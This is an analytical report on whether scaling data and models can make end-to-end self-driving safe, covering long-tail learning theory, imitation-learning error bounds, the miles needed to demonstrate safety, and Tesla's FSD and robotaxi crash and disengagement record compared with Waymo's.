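Reinforcement learning and related methods expose a model to the results of its own mistakes. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, built a fast simulator that draws vehicles and pedestrians as plain boxes. They first used reinforcement learning to train a small network that receives the exact position of everything in the scene. They then used this network as the expert to train a camera-based model with DAgger. During this training, the camera-based model controlled every car.

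In this simulator, plain imitation stopped improving after about 100 million steps, while the model that practised kept improving until training ended at 150 million. This suggests that the training method causes some closed-loop plateaus, perhaps including NVIDIA's, and that more recordings would not remove them.

The team then adapted the model to real camera images and tested it in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets. It scored 38.5, against 35.7 for the same network trained to imitate human driving. Both completed only about half of their routes on average. In the hardest scenarios, where other cars try to cause a crash, the imitation model did better, apparently because it drove fast enough to get away. When it crashed, it was going 5.3 metres per second on average, compared with 2.0 for the model that had practised. Rowe and colleagues note that their world of boxes has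 no debris, bad weather or difficult lighting.

When a driving model learns by practicing in a simulator, the simulator limits how far training can scale. *CLEAR* (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve a model first trained on recorded expert driving, and the scale of this training depended on how many copies of the CARLA driving simulator could run at once. CLEAR's developers have not yet investigated whether the result carries over to real roads.

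*DriveZero* (2026) also used an expert trained by reinforcement learning to train a camera-only model. The model scored 94.8 on NAVSIM, a test on short recorded scenes, which is the same as the human driver's score. But according to the figures in Li and colleagues, the human scores 100 for avoiding collisions and for staying on the road, and loses almost all of the missing 5.2 points for making too little progress. A model can therefore offset an occasional collision by making more progress. The best version of DriveVLA-W0 scores 93.0, close to the human, although it scores 99.3 for avoiding collisions, compared with the human's 100.

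### From falling curves to safe cars

Driving models improve with scale, and fairly smoothly if the design stays the same and data and model size grow together. How much they will improve is harder to predict. NVIDIA's forecasts were mostly too optimistic, as was Valeo's, and neither company predicted closed-loop driving performance. Waymo's simulated failures are the best evidence that a lower loss means better driving, but NVIDIA's one-kilometre plateau shows that this isn't guaranteed.

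Waymo's scaling curves are also for models that take the output of perception software as input. That input describes road users, road lines and traffic lights, but not traffic cones or a police officer's hand signals, which Waymo's cars had trouble with in 2026. A larger model can't learn to respond to things missing from its input. Waymo's newer foundation model uses the sensor data and may avoid this problem, but the company hasn't published a scaling curve for it.

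Of these studies, only Cruise's put a model in control of a real car. Huang and colleagues describe individual situations that the model handled well, but they don't report its mileage or how often a human took over. None of the curves predicts a crash rate. Waymo's cars have one injury crash per 1.5 million miles. A 30-second scenario at 30 mph covers a quarter of a mile, so that rate is about one injury crash in every six million such scenarios.

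## Whether better average performance removes rare failures

A driving model can perform very well on average and still fail badly in situations too rare to affect that average much. A car might drive perfectly except in one situation, which comes up once in a million miles and always ends with someone injured. That situation would take up only a few seconds in about 33,000 hours of driving, so fixing the fault would barely change the model's loss. Yet with the fault, the car would have more injury crashes per mile than Waymo's cars, which have one every 1.5 million miles.

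The three positions differ most over failures like this. People who think scale is enough expect rare failures to become rarer as the average improves. Sceptics expect this to happen too slowly, because there are so many rare situations and each needs its own examples. The engineering camp assumes some failures will remain, and uses maps, extra sensors and restricted routes to make them less harmful.

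### How much driving stays unfamiliar

Suppose we could number every driving situation from the commonest to the rarest, and the k-th had probability

p_k = C·k^−a

where a is greater than 1 and C makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a = 2, the tenth situation is 100 times rarer than the first. If a fleet records n situations at random, it misses the k-th with probability (1 − p_k)^n, or about e^(−n·p_k). It has therefore almost certainly recorded any situation much more common than one in n, and almost certainly missed any that is much rarer. The boundary lies near the rank K where p_K = 1/n, so K grows in proportion to n^(1/a).

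The share of future driving that is new to the fleet is roughly the total probability of everything beyond K. Adding up k^−a from K onwards gives a sum proportional to K^−(a−1). Replacing K with n^(1/a) then gives

unseen share ∝ n^−(a−1)/a

| a | Exponent | Data needed to cut the unseen share tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2/3 | 32 times as much |
| 2 | 1/2 | 100 times |
| 1.5 | 1/3 | 1,000 times |
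| 1.2 | 1/6 | 1,000,000 times |

With a = 2, about one in 1,400 of a fleet's future situations will be new to it after it has recorded a million situations, and about one in 14,000 after 100 million. Tesla's customers have driven about 63 times as far with driver assistance as Waymo's cars have without a driver. If Tesla could learn from all of those miles, its share of situations that are new would be about an eighth of Waymo's with a = 2, and a quarter with a = 1.5.

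In *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), Hutter derived this formula to explain why the error of learning systems so often follows a power law. His learner memorises examples and fails on anything new. Its progress is slow because of the long tail of rare situations. If there were a fixed number of equally likely situations, the error would fall exponentially with more data. If frequencies fell exponentially with rank, ten times the data would cut the error about tenfold. Chinchilla's fitted data exponent of 0.28 would correspond to a ≈ 1.4, at which a tenfold cut takes nearly 4,000 times the data.

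*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes learning in terms of skills instead of situations. In this theory, a model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. If each skill takes a fixed number of examples to learn, the loss falls with data at the same exponent as in Hutter's theory. The team tested this on an artificial dataset of 500 small tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Average loss fell smoothly, but the network learned each task quite suddenly, roughly in order of frequency. The pattern was less clear in real language models, where predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes, which suggests that each prediction uses several skills.

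If driving works like this, a smooth loss curve can't show whether a model has learned to handle a particular rare situation. Suppose the model needs 100 examples to learn a situation that arises once in 10 million miles. The fleet must then drive about a billion miles to collect them, and the model may show no progress on that situation until then.

A neural network should do better than Hutter's memoriser. It may brake for a sofa on the road without ever having seen one, because it has learned to brake for other large objects. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that a rare case isn't necessarily difficult, even if it never appeared during development. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) also covers data generated by hidden rules, where performance depends on how many of the rules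 a model can infer. This kind of generalisation makes the effective value of *a* for driving hard to measure. Some situations, such as a pedestrian almost completely hidden behind a van, also stay difficult however often the fleet encounters them.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The long-tail formula treats each situation as a separate draw, but a model's mistakes affect what it encounters next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) discusses a T²ε bound on the expected damage from mistakes by models that only copy demonstrations, where T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate. If a robot sends ten commands a second and gets one in 100,000 wrong, the expected damage is at most 3.6 bad steps per attempt at a one-minute task (T = 600) and 360 at a ten-minute task. If mistakes had no after-effects,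 the figures would be 0.006 and 0.06.

With DAgger's expert corrections, the bound becomes uTε. Here ε is the model's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, and u is the most harm one wrong action can do if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When a car drifts towards the edge of its lane, an expert can steer it back within a few steps, so u is small. When it hits a pedestrian, nothing the expert does next can undo the harm, and u can be as large as T, the length of the task. Expert corrections therefore work well against drifting but much less well against the most serious mistakes.

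Newer theory is more favourable to plain imitation. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed training with the same kind of loss as language models use. They measured how closely a model reproduces whole demonstrations, rather than counting errors step by step. They found that the damage from errors need only grow in proportion to the task's length, T, and doesn't grow with T at all if failing a long task is no worse than failing a short one. In their tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks were no harder to imitate.

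These results hold only if the network can represent the expert's behaviour and uses the same parameters at every step. The expert must also do the same thing every time the same situation occurs, which human drivers don't. If the expert's behaviour varies, the damage can again grow with the square of T unless mistakes are recoverable.

Steering angles and gripper positions are also a problem because they are continuous, so a model never matches them exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the resulting errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system where disturbances normally die out. At 5% growth per step, an error is about 130 times as large after 100 steps. The proof covers simple imitators, whose actions depend smoothly on the current state. Such a model may be unable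 to tell from the demonstrations which of two systems it is controlling, and the action that stabilizes one can destabilize the other. Demonstrations that cover enough of the area around the ideal path avoid the problem.

Many robot models predict a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, and carry it out before planning again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proved that long enough chunks keep errors under control if the system settles down by itself after a disturbance. But in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) injected small errors into twelve manipulation tasks and rarely found states where the errors clearly shrank. Where he could measure a trend, the errors often grew, and replanning seldom reversed this.

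Chunks do help in practice, possibly for a different reason. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) argues that the later actions in a chunk benefit from relying on an observation made before the robot had drifted far from familiar situations.

Zhang and colleagues also recommend adding noise to some demonstrations, so that the expert has to show how to recover. Adding noise is easy with a robot arm but dangerous in traffic.

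### No second attempt

People can tolerate far more errors from a chatbot than from a car. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer 5% of the time and the user can recognise it, asking again cuts the failure rate to 0.25%, assuming the errors are independent. A third attempt cuts it to about 0.01%. For code and formal proofs, a program can do much of the checking, so developers can let a model fail thousands of times and keep the attempt that worked. Retrying can't undo a car crash. Robots fall in between, since a robot can refold a shirt in half a minute but can't undo breaking a glass.

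The safety standard may also rise as fleets grow, because ten times as many cars will have ten times as many crashes at the same crash rate. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, argues that robotaxis must be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers if they are to expand, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

### How many miles it takes to prove safety

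If crashes of a given type happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the probability of driving m miles without one is e^(−rm). This probability is 5% when m = ln(20)/r, or about 3/r. A fleet that drives 3/r miles without such a crash has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below r.

*Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, from the US road safety agency NHTSA, puts the death rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.02 per 100 million miles. The table applies the rule to that rate and to the human crash rates that Waymo uses for comparison.

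| Event | Human rate | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million |
| Crash with an airbag deployed | 1.61 per million miles | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million |
| Death, all US roads | 1.02 per 100 million miles | 294 million |

Waymo has driven far enough to show a large reduction in injuries, but a reduction in deaths is much harder to show. Its 271.3 million driverless miles would be slightly too few even if nobody had died in a crash involving its cars. One death would raise the number of miles needed to 465 million, and two deaths would raise it to 617 million. Waymo's main figures also combine deaths with serious injuries.

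A safe fleet can also fail this test by chance. A fleet with a death rate 80% below the human rate would have only a 55% chance of driving 294 million miles without a death. If a fleet's death rate equaled the human rate, measuring it to within 20% would take about 9.4 billion miles, with about 96 deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock concluded from similar calculations that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence of safety. Using the death rate at the time, they calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to pass the test, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*.

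The national rate is also a poor comparison for a city taxi, because it includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles. The comparison also has to count the same thing on both sides. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but these involved 3.3 vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. A fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would seem to crash 1.8 times as often if its rate were compared with 1.9.

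Software updates make it even harder to collect enough miles. Reimer points out that Waymo's cars may drive differently today than they did when they covered many of those miles. Suppose a company releases new software every month and its fleet drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in February. Each version would cover about 17 million miles, enough to check for serious injuries but only a seventeenth of the 294 million needed to check the death rate. Driving that many miles in a month would take about 51,000 cars.

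Miles driven by earlier versions still provide some evidence about a new one, because most of a car's behaviour carries over. How much to discount them is a matter of judgement, which is harder for an end-to-end model because retraining can change any part of its behaviour. Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether each release is ready, and afterwards uses the crash record to check that the process worked. Developers who expect scale to be enough will need something similar, because the faster they improve their models, the fewer miles each version will have driven.

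### Looking for rare events on purpose

Tesla addresses the long tail by searching its fleet's footage for unusual moments. This greatly reduces the footage needed for training, but it doesn't reduce the distance the fleet must drive in the formula above, because a filter can only keep what a car has encountered. The number of distinct situations a fleet encounters grows as n^(1/a), so with a = 2, a tenfold cut in the unseen share takes 100 times the driving but only ten times as many distinct clips. With a = 1.5, it takes 1,000 times the driving and 100 times the clips.

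A large fleet is even more useful once engineers know what to look for. An event that happens once in 10 million miles comes up about four times a day in Tesla's fleet, which drives 40 million miles a day. Collecting 100 examples would take Tesla 25 days, but it would take Waymo nearly five years at its February mileage.

Finding failures that nobody has thought of is harder. Tesla's trigger, which flags wrong predictions, should catch many of them. It would probably miss a car that drives into an empty closed lane, because the road ahead matches the model's prediction.

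Finding a failure doesn't guarantee a fix. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after at least 13 incidents in which its cars entered closed freeway lanes (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). Some of the cars had passed signs saying that the ramp was closed (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The problem came back in the autumn and led to another recall (Chen, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, 2026). Whether the June fix relied on new training examples or a hand-written rule, it didn't cover every case.

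### Generating what the fleet hasn't seen

Developers can also generate rare scenarios with a learned simulator like Tesla's. This should work best for unusual combinations of familiar things. A network that has learned what heavy rain looks like and how cars cut in can probably combine the two, even if the fleet has rarely filmed both at once. It has much less relevant data for simulating a lorry dropping a kind of cargo that no car has filmed, and developers have no recording to check the result against.

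Simulation can also help estimate how often a car would crash. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) starts from a distribution of traffic conditions and driver behaviour, and estimates the probability that a numerical measure of safety falls below a threshold. For an event that happens once in six million scenarios, random sampling takes about 600 million scenarios to estimate the rate to within roughly 10%. A common shortcut is to make dangerous behaviour more frequent and give each crash less weight. If the simulator makes the relevant behaviour 1,000 times as common and counts each crash as a thousandth of a crash, 600,000 scenarios could be enough. But the estimate still depends on the assumed traffic. If drivers run red lights ten times as often as the simulator assumes, it underestimates the resulting crashes by about the same factor.

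Reinforcement learning can train a model in generated scenarios, which avoids much of the compounding error in imitation learning. But training gets less efficient as the model improves, because a car that crashes once in a million simulated miles has to drive a million miles for each new crash to learn from. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the long-tail problem to this rarity combined with the huge number of variables in a traffic scene. Developers can collect examples faster by starting each simulation just before a likely crash, but only if they know which crashes are likely.

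### Knowing when to stop

A model doesn't need to handle every situation if it can detect the ones it can't handle, then stop or get help from a person. This would weaken the long-tail argument considerably, since an unfamiliar situation would cause a delay instead of a crash. Waymo's cars already do this when they contact remote agents.

The difficulty is recognising danger without constant false alarms. Suppose a car checks for danger once a second and wrongly raises the alarm in 0.1% of ordinary moments. At 30 mph, that is one false alarm every eight miles. If a dangerous moment comes once in 10,000 miles, there are about 1,200 false alarms for each real one. *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that existing methods tend either to be too cautious or to overlook dangerous events. It proposes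 training in stages, each on data with a higher share of rare events.

Waymo's agents could handle a false alarm every eight miles, or about 41 requests an hour per agent. They would respond too slowly to prevent most crashes, so the car has to brake by itself before requesting help. Stopping is usually safe on a quiet city street, but a car stopped on a freeway is a hazard. Also, if the car fails to recognise that a lane is closed, the closure won't trigger a request.

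## Tesla's camera-based driving record

Tesla is the closest thing to a direct test of whether scaling can deliver self-driving cars, because it has by far the most driving data and relies on cameras alone. If scaling works, Tesla's driving failures should have become much rarer over the years.

### Forecasts and hardware

Elon Musk has attached dates to full autonomy since October 2016, when Tesla announced that all its new cars had the hardware for it.

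| Date | Musk's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | The drive never took place |
| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla had none until June 2025 |
| January 2025 | Paid driverless rides in Austin in June 2025 | Rides began on time, but with a safety monitor in each car until January 2026 |
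| July 2025 | Robotaxis for about half the US population by the end of 2025 | Tesla served Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with staff on board |

The 2016 hardware was not enough either. Tesla has since replaced the computer. It also dropped the forward radar in May 2021 and the short-range ultrasonic sensors in 2022, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026). Some engineers reportedly warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras. In private messages to Electrek's editor, Musk accepted that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed and that ordinary radar added more noise than signal. High-resolution radars are now widely available.

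In early 2024, version 12 of FSD replaced most of Tesla's hand-written driving code with an end-to-end network. Version 13 was too demanding for the computers in many of the cars on the road. It ran only on HW4, which Tesla introduced in 2023, and cars with the older HW3 got version 12.6 instead. Musk acknowledged in January 2025 that Tesla would have to replace the HW3 computers of customers who had bought FSD.

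### Miles per critical disengagement

Tesla doesn't publish how often its customers take over from the software. The FSD Community Tracker collects this information from owners who volunteer to log their drives. In a 2026 analysis of the tracker's database, for each version Dominik Roth picked the release with the most data, and he added the average for all of version 14 up to June 2026.

| FSD version | Miles per critical disengagement |
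|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 128 |
| 11.4.4 | 208 |
| 12.6.4 | 209 |
| 13.2.9 | 395 |
| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 |
| All of version 14, June 2026 | 1,950 |

Someone who drives 1,000 miles a month would have had a critical disengagement about every four days with version 10 and about every two months with version 14. This fifteenfold improvement over four years was uneven. Version 12's end-to-end network did no better than the partly hand-written version 11, perhaps partly because version 12.6.4 ran on an older computer, HW3. Miles between critical disengagements nearly doubled with version 13, but the gain came from both new software and a faster computer, and the tracker's data can't separate their effects.

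### Did version 14 get worse?

The tracker's first figures for version 14 were much better than this. Version 14.1 reached 9,300 city miles per critical disengagement, but the figure for version 14.2 fell almost to the level of version 13. Roth considered three explanations. Tesla had given 14.1 only to early-access users, then offered 14.2 as a free trial in about 1.5 million cars, so inexperienced drivers might have pulled down the average. The software might also have got worse, or the original figure might have been a fluke based on too few drives.

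Roth concluded that it was mostly a fluke, which is plausible. Two critical disengagements in 18,600 miles would give an average of 9,300 miles per disengagement, but the true average could be anywhere from about 2,600 to 77,000 miles.

His evidence against the other two explanations is weaker. To check for inexperienced drivers, he left out everyone with less than 50 miles in the tracker. The share of drives without a critical disengagement changed by no more than half a percentage point for any version, so he ruled out that explanation. But half a point can reflect a large change in miles between critical disengagements. If an average drive is 10 miles, a car with one critical disengagement per 9,300 miles completes 99.9% of its drives without one, and a car with one per 1,950 miles completes 99.5%. The whole drop from 9,300 miles to 1,950 would then change the share by only about 0.4 points,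 which is within the range he treated as negligible.

To check whether the software had got worse, Roth extracted the records of 387 testers and looked for those who had used both versions 13 and 14. Only 17 had usable figures for both. On average, their share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by 1.6 percentage points, and 12 of the 17 improved or held steady. Seventeen coin tosses would produce at least 12 heads about 7% of the time. The 17 are also unrepresentative, because the database has no usable rate for a version on which a tester had no critical disengagements. Roth therefore had to leave out testers who had none on version 14, and those who had some on version 14 but none on version 13.

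He did find one setback, in version 14.3.2. Tesla had rewritten the compiler, the program that translates the network into instructions for the car's chip, and owners then reported more needless braking and more navigation errors. Critical disengagements did not become more common, and the next release was already doing better.

Roth puts the true figure for version 14 at 1,500 to 2,000 miles per critical disengagement and calls this a five- to eightfold improvement on version 13. Compared with the 395 miles he uses for version 13 in his forecast, the improvement is only four- to fivefold. He also notes that 76% of the testers' records for version 14 contain no critical disengagement, and says the software is so reliable that the measure is becoming hard to compute. But at one critical disengagement per 1,950 miles, we would expect 76% of records to contain none if each tester had driven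 only about 535 miles.

### A forecast of 2031

If Roth's fitted trend continues, FSD would become reliable enough to drive without supervision around the start of 2031. He gives a range of 2030 to 2033. His target is the level at which Waymo removed its safety drivers, about 30,000 city miles per disengagement. City streets make up about 62% of the miles in the tracker, so he converts this to 48,000 miles on all roads. Version 14 drives 1,950 miles per disengagement, so it would have to improve by a factor of 24.6, or 4.6 doublings. On his curve, each doubling takes 0.97 years, for a total of about four and a half years from June 2026.

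The curve is based on only the six points in the table above, and Roth gives each one twice the weight of the one before. The last two therefore carry about three-quarters of the weight, although they overlap, because the average for version 14 includes 14.2.2.5. That average also includes the early drives with 14.1 that Roth considers unreliable. Starting from 1,051 miles instead would add about a year to the forecast.

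The choice of period matters even more. Between versions 10 and 13, the distance doubled about every 1.8 years, and at that pace Tesla would reach the target around 2035. Since version 13 it has doubled about every six months, a pace that would reach the target in 2028. Roth says his prediction interval spans about a factor of 100 by 2032. That is a factor of ten in each direction, or more than three years of doublings, so his three-year range looks too narrow.

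The data also come from volunteers, who decide for themselves what counts as critical. As they come to trust the software, they may wait longer before taking over, and they learn which junctions to avoid. Both habits raise the figure even if the car doesn't improve. Waymo's figure came from trained safety drivers and wasn't limited to critical disengagements, so a fair target for critical ones would be higher than 48,000 miles. The forecast is best read as a sign that Tesla's customer software still needs to improve a lot on ordinary roads.

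### Driverless taxis

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars (Claims Journal, 2026) and began removing the safety monitors on 22 January 2026. By the July earnings call, the cars had driven 380,000 miles with no one on board to supervise and, according to Tesla, with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026). That total had reached nearly 2 million miles by the end of September (苏, 2026). Kothari has since reported more than 10 million autonomous miles, though that figure may include miles with a monitor in the car.

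On 3 September Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It started with a small number of cars and had ten times as many about a month later. In October NHTSA estimated that Tesla had about 1,000 robotaxis, including Cybercabs and Model Ys. Waymo's fleet is more than four times as large.

Brad Munchen, an analyst and critic of Tesla who writes under the name Motorhead, has published the most detailed count of Tesla's robotaxi crashes. His *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) uses the reports that Tesla must file with NHTSA, and counts 43 crashes between July 2025 and September 2026, 19 with a safety monitor on board and 24 without one. Earlier counts of the same filings fit this total. Claims Journal reported 14 crashes in roughly the first eight months, and EVwire listed 17 up to March 2026. More have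 followed, including eight in about two months involving Cybercabs alone, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026).

Twenty-four crashes in 2 million miles is one per 83,000 miles. If crashes happen independently, the 95% interval runs from one per 56,000 miles to one per 130,000. TechSpot reported a similar early rate for the cars with monitors, with four crashes in about 250,000 miles, or one per 62,500.

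The crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis fell from about one per 50,000 miles to one per 100,000, although with so few crashes the difference could partly be luck. The cars had nine driverless crashes up to the end of July, when they had driven perhaps 400,000 to 500,000 miles, and 15 over the next 1.5 million miles or so. Motorhead argues that the robotaxis are getting less safe because their crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but their mileage rose faster.

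### Why the crash rate is hard to compare with people's

American drivers are in about 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles, and Tesla's driverless cars had 12 reportable crashes per million. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because NHTSA's rules make Tesla report minor contacts that a human driver would probably never mention to the police. EVwire gives an average speed of 5.9 mph for the 17 crashes up to March. In several of them, the Tesla was stopped when another vehicle, a scooter or a pedicab hit it. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* concluded that most were not the software's fault, although some were worrying. IIHS has published a comparison for Waymo that leaves out trivial incidents, but nobody has published one for Tesla.

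Injuries allow a somewhat fairer comparison. Motorhead mentions one driverless crash with an injury, which sent someone to hospital. Over 2 million miles, human drivers would have had about 7.5 injury crashes at the average human rate Waymo uses for comparison, or about four at the human rate it uses for Phoenix. Waymo's own cars would have had about 1.3. So Tesla's driverless cars may well injure fewer people than human drivers do, and their injury record so far is compatible with Waymo's. But the evidence is thin, and crash reports can change later. Tesla first reported a July 2025 crash as property damage only, then added injuries to the report in December, according to Claims Journal. Two million miles is also less than 1% of what Tesla would need to show a death rate below the human one.

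Tesla's cars also get help from remote operators, who can steer, brake and accelerate. Waymo's remote agents give advice instead. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla, three of them since January 2026. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself before the operator took over. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes the filing for one of these crashes, which involved a Model Y. More than 2,700 reports from Waymo and the robotaxi company Zoox include no crash with a remote operator driving.

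A car that people sometimes drive remotely can still be Level 4 if it can first stop safely by itself, which these cars mostly seem to have done. But remote driving makes Tesla's mileage harder to interpret, because the filings cover only crashes. Outsiders don't know how many of the 2 million miles people drove remotely, or how often the software got stuck.

At the tracker's rate of one critical disengagement per 1,950 miles, a customer supervising the car for 2 million miles would take over about 1,000 times. The driverless cars had 24 crashes, many of them caused by others. Most critical disengagements probably don't prevent a crash. The robotaxis probably also do much better than customers' cars, because Tesla limits where they go and runs newer software on them.

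### Tesla's safety claims

Tesla's executives make much stronger claims about the software its customers use. Its chief financial officer has called a car with FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a human, and Musk has used a chart to claim 85% fewer crashes. Senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal disputed the figures behind such claims in a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, drawing on a Reuters investigation (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

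Tesla compared crashes in which its cars' airbags deployed with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. Many milder crashes also require towing, so the comparison makes human drivers look worse. The senators note that federal data on airbag crashes were available. Tesla also compared its cars with the average American car, which is much older and less likely to have automatic emergency braking.

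Two other problems affect which crashes Tesla counts. It attributes a crash to FSD only if the software was on within five seconds of the impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD drifts towards a barrier and the driver takes control six seconds before hitting it, Tesla doesn't count the crash as an FSD crash. Tesla also relies on the car to send the data, and a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends it. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that damage and poor mobile coverage can affect which events it captures.

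The biggest problem, which would remain even after correcting the other four, is that a person is supervising. Tesla reports one major crash per 5.3 million miles with FSD (Supervised). Roth divides this by 1,950, the number of miles per critical disengagement, and gets about 2,700 critical disengagements for every major crash. The low crash rate therefore shows how well the software and an attentive driver do together. If one in 100 of those critical disengagements would have become a major crash without the driver, the software alone would have one every 195,000 miles.

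Outsiders can't easily produce better numbers because NHTSA doesn't require companies to report mileage and Tesla withholds most details of its crashes. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla files about 85% of the industry's reports on crashes with driver assistance, nearly 4,000 in total, and blacks out the description in 99.9% of them. Tesla's customers probably drive more miles with such systems than anyone else's, so its share of the reports is not alarming in itself. Tesla did eventually publish the descriptions of the first 17 robotaxi crashes.

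Electrek has been matching the redacted reports with local news about fatal crashes. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported that by November it had identified three more in which Tesla said FSD or its simpler predecessor, Autopilot, was on. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reported that in two other fatal crashes, Teslas with driver assistance on had stopped in live traffic lanes, and that Tesla redacted the reasons. These cases show that people have died while the software was on, but without mileage or causes, they don't establish a fatality rate.

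### Federal investigations

NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations of individual Tesla crashes since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). The agency's broader inquiries are more useful here because they are meant to find patterns.

| Subject | Opened | Vehicles | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSD in poor visibility | October 2024 | 3.2 million | Nine crashes, one of them fatal |
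| FSD breaking traffic laws | October 2025 | 2.9 million | 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries |
| Cybercab's safety certification | September 2026 | about 1,000 | The car's lack of conventional controls |
| Robotaxis speeding in school zones | October 2026 | about 1,000 | A petition with three links to videos |

The visibility investigation bears most directly on Tesla's choice of sensors. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes in which glare, fog or dust impaired the cameras, and FSD either didn't detect the problem or warned the driver only just before the impact. In further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's files, the software had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since updated the system that detects poor visibility. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three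 of the nine crashes.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded this inquiry to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it either closes the case or seeks a recall. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) then demanded the background to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of driving with cameras alone. Electrek expects the document to contain evidence that radar detects things the cameras miss, but its contents aren't public, and its title is only weak evidence of what it says. NHTSA also asked why, in 2024, Tesla changed the alert for impaired cameras from red to yellow and removed its chime.

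NHTSA's traffic-law investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists cars that drove through red lights, turned into oncoming lanes or went straight on from a turn-only lane. Some stopped at a red light, then set off before it changed. Several incidents happened at a single intersection in Joppa, Maryland, until Tesla acted to address the problem there.

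The robotaxi inquiries are at an earlier stage. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) only opens a review of whether to investigate. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) covers how Tesla certified that a car without pedals meets federal safety standards, which has little to do with how well the software drives.

### Why has progress been slow?

The nine visibility crashes are the best evidence that the sensors are the problem. If glare hides a stopped lorry from every camera, a larger network still can't detect it and can at most learn to slow down when its view is blocked. This missing information sets a minimum for Tesla's error, much like the irreducible loss in a scaling law, and only better cameras or other sensors can lower it.

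But poor visibility can't explain most of the takeovers. Roth gives lane choice and navigation or map errors as the two main categories of failure. The car also drives through red lights that its cameras can see. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) reports that FSD often exceeded speed limits and tried to overtake cyclists on streets where the law prohibits it. Lidar would help with almost none of this. A detailed map with lanes and speed limits would probably help, so Tesla's failures support the engineering camp's case for maps more than its case for lidar.

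The car's computer is a more likely limit, because it caps the size of the model. Tesla's next chip, AI5, should have about ten times the computing power of the current one, according to 苏. If that allows ten times the parameters, training the larger model well would take about 39 times the compute and five times the examples, based on Waymo's fitted exponents. Tesla has plenty of both. The faster progress since version 13 fits this explanation, although Tesla changed its software and training at the same time. If the explanation is right, scaling works, but Tesla sold millions of cars with computers too weak to benefit fully.

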